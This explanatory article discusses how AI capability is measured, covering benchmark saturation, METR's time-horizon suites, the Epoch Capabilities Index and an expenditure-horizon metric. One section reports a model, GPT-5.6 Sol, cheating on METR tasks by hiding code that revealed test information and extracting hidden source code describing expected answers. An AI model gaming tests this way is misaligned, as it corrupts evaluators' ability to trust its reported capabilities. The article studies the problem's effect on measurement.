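Once a model has solved nearly every problem in a benchmark, its score can barely rise, even if the model can be made to do much more. Giving Astra better tools, a larger budget and ten attempts at each Tier 4 problem would raise its score by one problem at most, even if those changes helped it solve many harder problems. Two models that both solved all 43 problems could also differ greatly on problems that take a mathematician a year.

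A nearly perfect score can just as easily make a model look more capable than it is. Astra has mastered Tier 4, but that is far from mastering mathematics. It solved only 2 of the 68 open conjectures in Epoch AI's test within the standard budget. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had outscored people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

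Stricter marking can keep a test informative for longer. AA-AnalystAgent, a test of work with real spreadsheets and reports, can require a model to answer correctly on each of five attempts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure of 62.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If one model has a 90% chance on each independent attempt and another has 98%, their chances of getting all five right are 59% and 90%, so a gap of 8 points becomes one of 31. This reveals differences in reliability, but it can't show whether either model could do harder work, and it doesn't fix questions with wrong answer keys.

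### When the longest tasks are too short

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it isn't capped at 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%.

To locate that crossing accurately, METR needs long tasks that the model usually fails as well as short ones it usually completes. The suite it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five were meant to take 16 hours or longer. One extra success on those five tasks raises their success rate by 20 percentage points.

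How long people take on long tasks is also uncertain. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the rest.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability.

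The choice of tasks also matters. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, removed or repaired some of the old ones, and switched testing software. The table shows how the same models' 50% horizons changed.

| | Earlier suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
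| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. The faster doubling came from lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models, although none of the models had changed. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, so the two suites' results are consistent. A difference of 20 days in the doubling time is too small to interpret as a change in the pace of AI progress. In its progress report the following month, METR described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

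### Three horizons for one model

Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol created a different kind of uncertainty. METR (2026) detected more of it in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one intermediate submission, Sol hid code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

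METR had to decide how to count those attempts. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the results.

| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours |

The longest horizon is at least 24 times the shortest. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks. The confidence interval for the 71-hour figure runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

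When a model cheats on a task, we learn little about whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have, so the 11.3-hour figure may be too low. It could also be too high, because METR may have missed some of the cheating. The remedy is to fix the bug the model exploited and run the task again. METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might increase the number of honest attempts.

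METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research work, which fits 11.3 hours much better than 270. It reached this conclusion under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the published summary.

### METR's harder suite

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people much longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, including tests of judgement on which models still fell short of people.

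*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025, multiplies it by a little over 3 a year. The 89-day doubling time that METR calculated in January for models since 2024 would multiply it by 17. These trends cover different tasks and years, so a doubling time of 3.6 months rather than 89 days doesn't show that progress has slowed.

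The new tasks raise the longest horizon that can be measured, but models may soon reach it. If a suite has enough tasks to measure horizons four times as long as the best model's, newer models will reach that limit after two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace.

Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four people attempt each task. If a task takes a skilled person a month (160 hours) and each hour costs $150, four attempts cost $96,000. Thirty such tasks would cost almost $3 million, and some of the attempts would fail. Test designers therefore have a strong reason to estimate, rather than measure, how long people take on the tasks that matter most for testing the best models.

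*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human times matter. It is a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous author who used AI to write nearly all of the code. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Allowing for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to Astra's figure of 40 hours, or one working week, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

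The doubling time is steadier because many errors cancel out. If every human time is half what it should be, every model's horizon is too, but each new model still improves on the last by the same multiple. An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel out. For example, METR may have found better programmers for its harder tasks. The human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy tasks, which would make the newest models' horizons too short as well. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this and has asked METR for the data.

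### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins different tests

METR puts easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing people. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the scores of the AI models themselves. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as an application of item-response theory, a set of statistical methods for estimating how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time. In its simplest form,

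score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. The table uses invented values of D = 130 for an easy benchmark, D = 150 for a hard one, and k = 0.15 for both.

| Capability (C) | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 82% | 18% |
| 155 | 98% | 68% |
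| 165 | 99.5% | 90% |

The last two models differ by less than 2 points on the easy benchmark but by about 22 on the hard one. When a benchmark saturates, a harder one can replace it, but some models need to be tested on both and score well away from 0% and 100% on each. In this example, the model at 140 meets that condition. Its two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so a statistician can compare an old model tested only on the easy benchmark with a new model tested only on the hard one.

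This method can measure improvement past the ceiling of any single benchmark, but it needs harder benchmarks to do so. One candidate is GDPx, a set of tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scores only 12%. That appears to leave a lot of room for scores to rise, although an audit might find that no one could earn some of the remaining 88%.

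Faults in a benchmark also distort any index built on it. Suppose 10% of the answer keys in the easy benchmark are wrong. The model at 165 then scores about 90% instead of 99.5%. From that score, the formula would give it a capability of about 144, and the model at 155 would get 143. Two models that are 10 points apart would seem practically equal. Adding more benchmarks makes the index less dependent on the faulty one, but its maintainers still have to find and correct the faults. The index will also contain errors if the testers used poor prompts or scaffolds, or if the models had seen the questions in training.

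The index's units are another limitation. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat. In the formula above, every 10 points of C change the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But the step from 140 to 150 may not be as useful, or as difficult to achieve, as the step from 150 to 160. The index is therefore better suited to ranking models than to showing that progress has doubled in speed.

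Estimates of the index's growth need the same care. The iXBT article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The gap could come from faster progress, the choice of starting date, or differences between the two versions.

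Researchers also use the index to estimate time horizons that METR can't measure directly, as Naam did for his comparison with real work. They work out how horizons rose with ECI scores among older models, then assume the same relationship holds for newer ones. METR's old suite had too few long tasks to check that assumption at long horizons. With its harder suite, researchers can check it up to about a working week.

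### Measuring the size of an improvement

A pass-or-fail test can't measure further improvement once a model passes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a measure METR has tried that continues to record improvement. This "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is better value than the person only below that budget.

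METR's example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, and METR estimates that each further 1% speedup costs about $2,500 in human work. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

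The contest has no answer key or maximum score, so a better model could keep shortening the time and METR could keep measuring the difference. But the hardware physically limits how short the time can get, and each record is harder to beat than the last. The models started from the 78th record, which volunteers had reached after years of work, so a model that made no progress from that record might still have found large improvements in a program that nobody had optimised.
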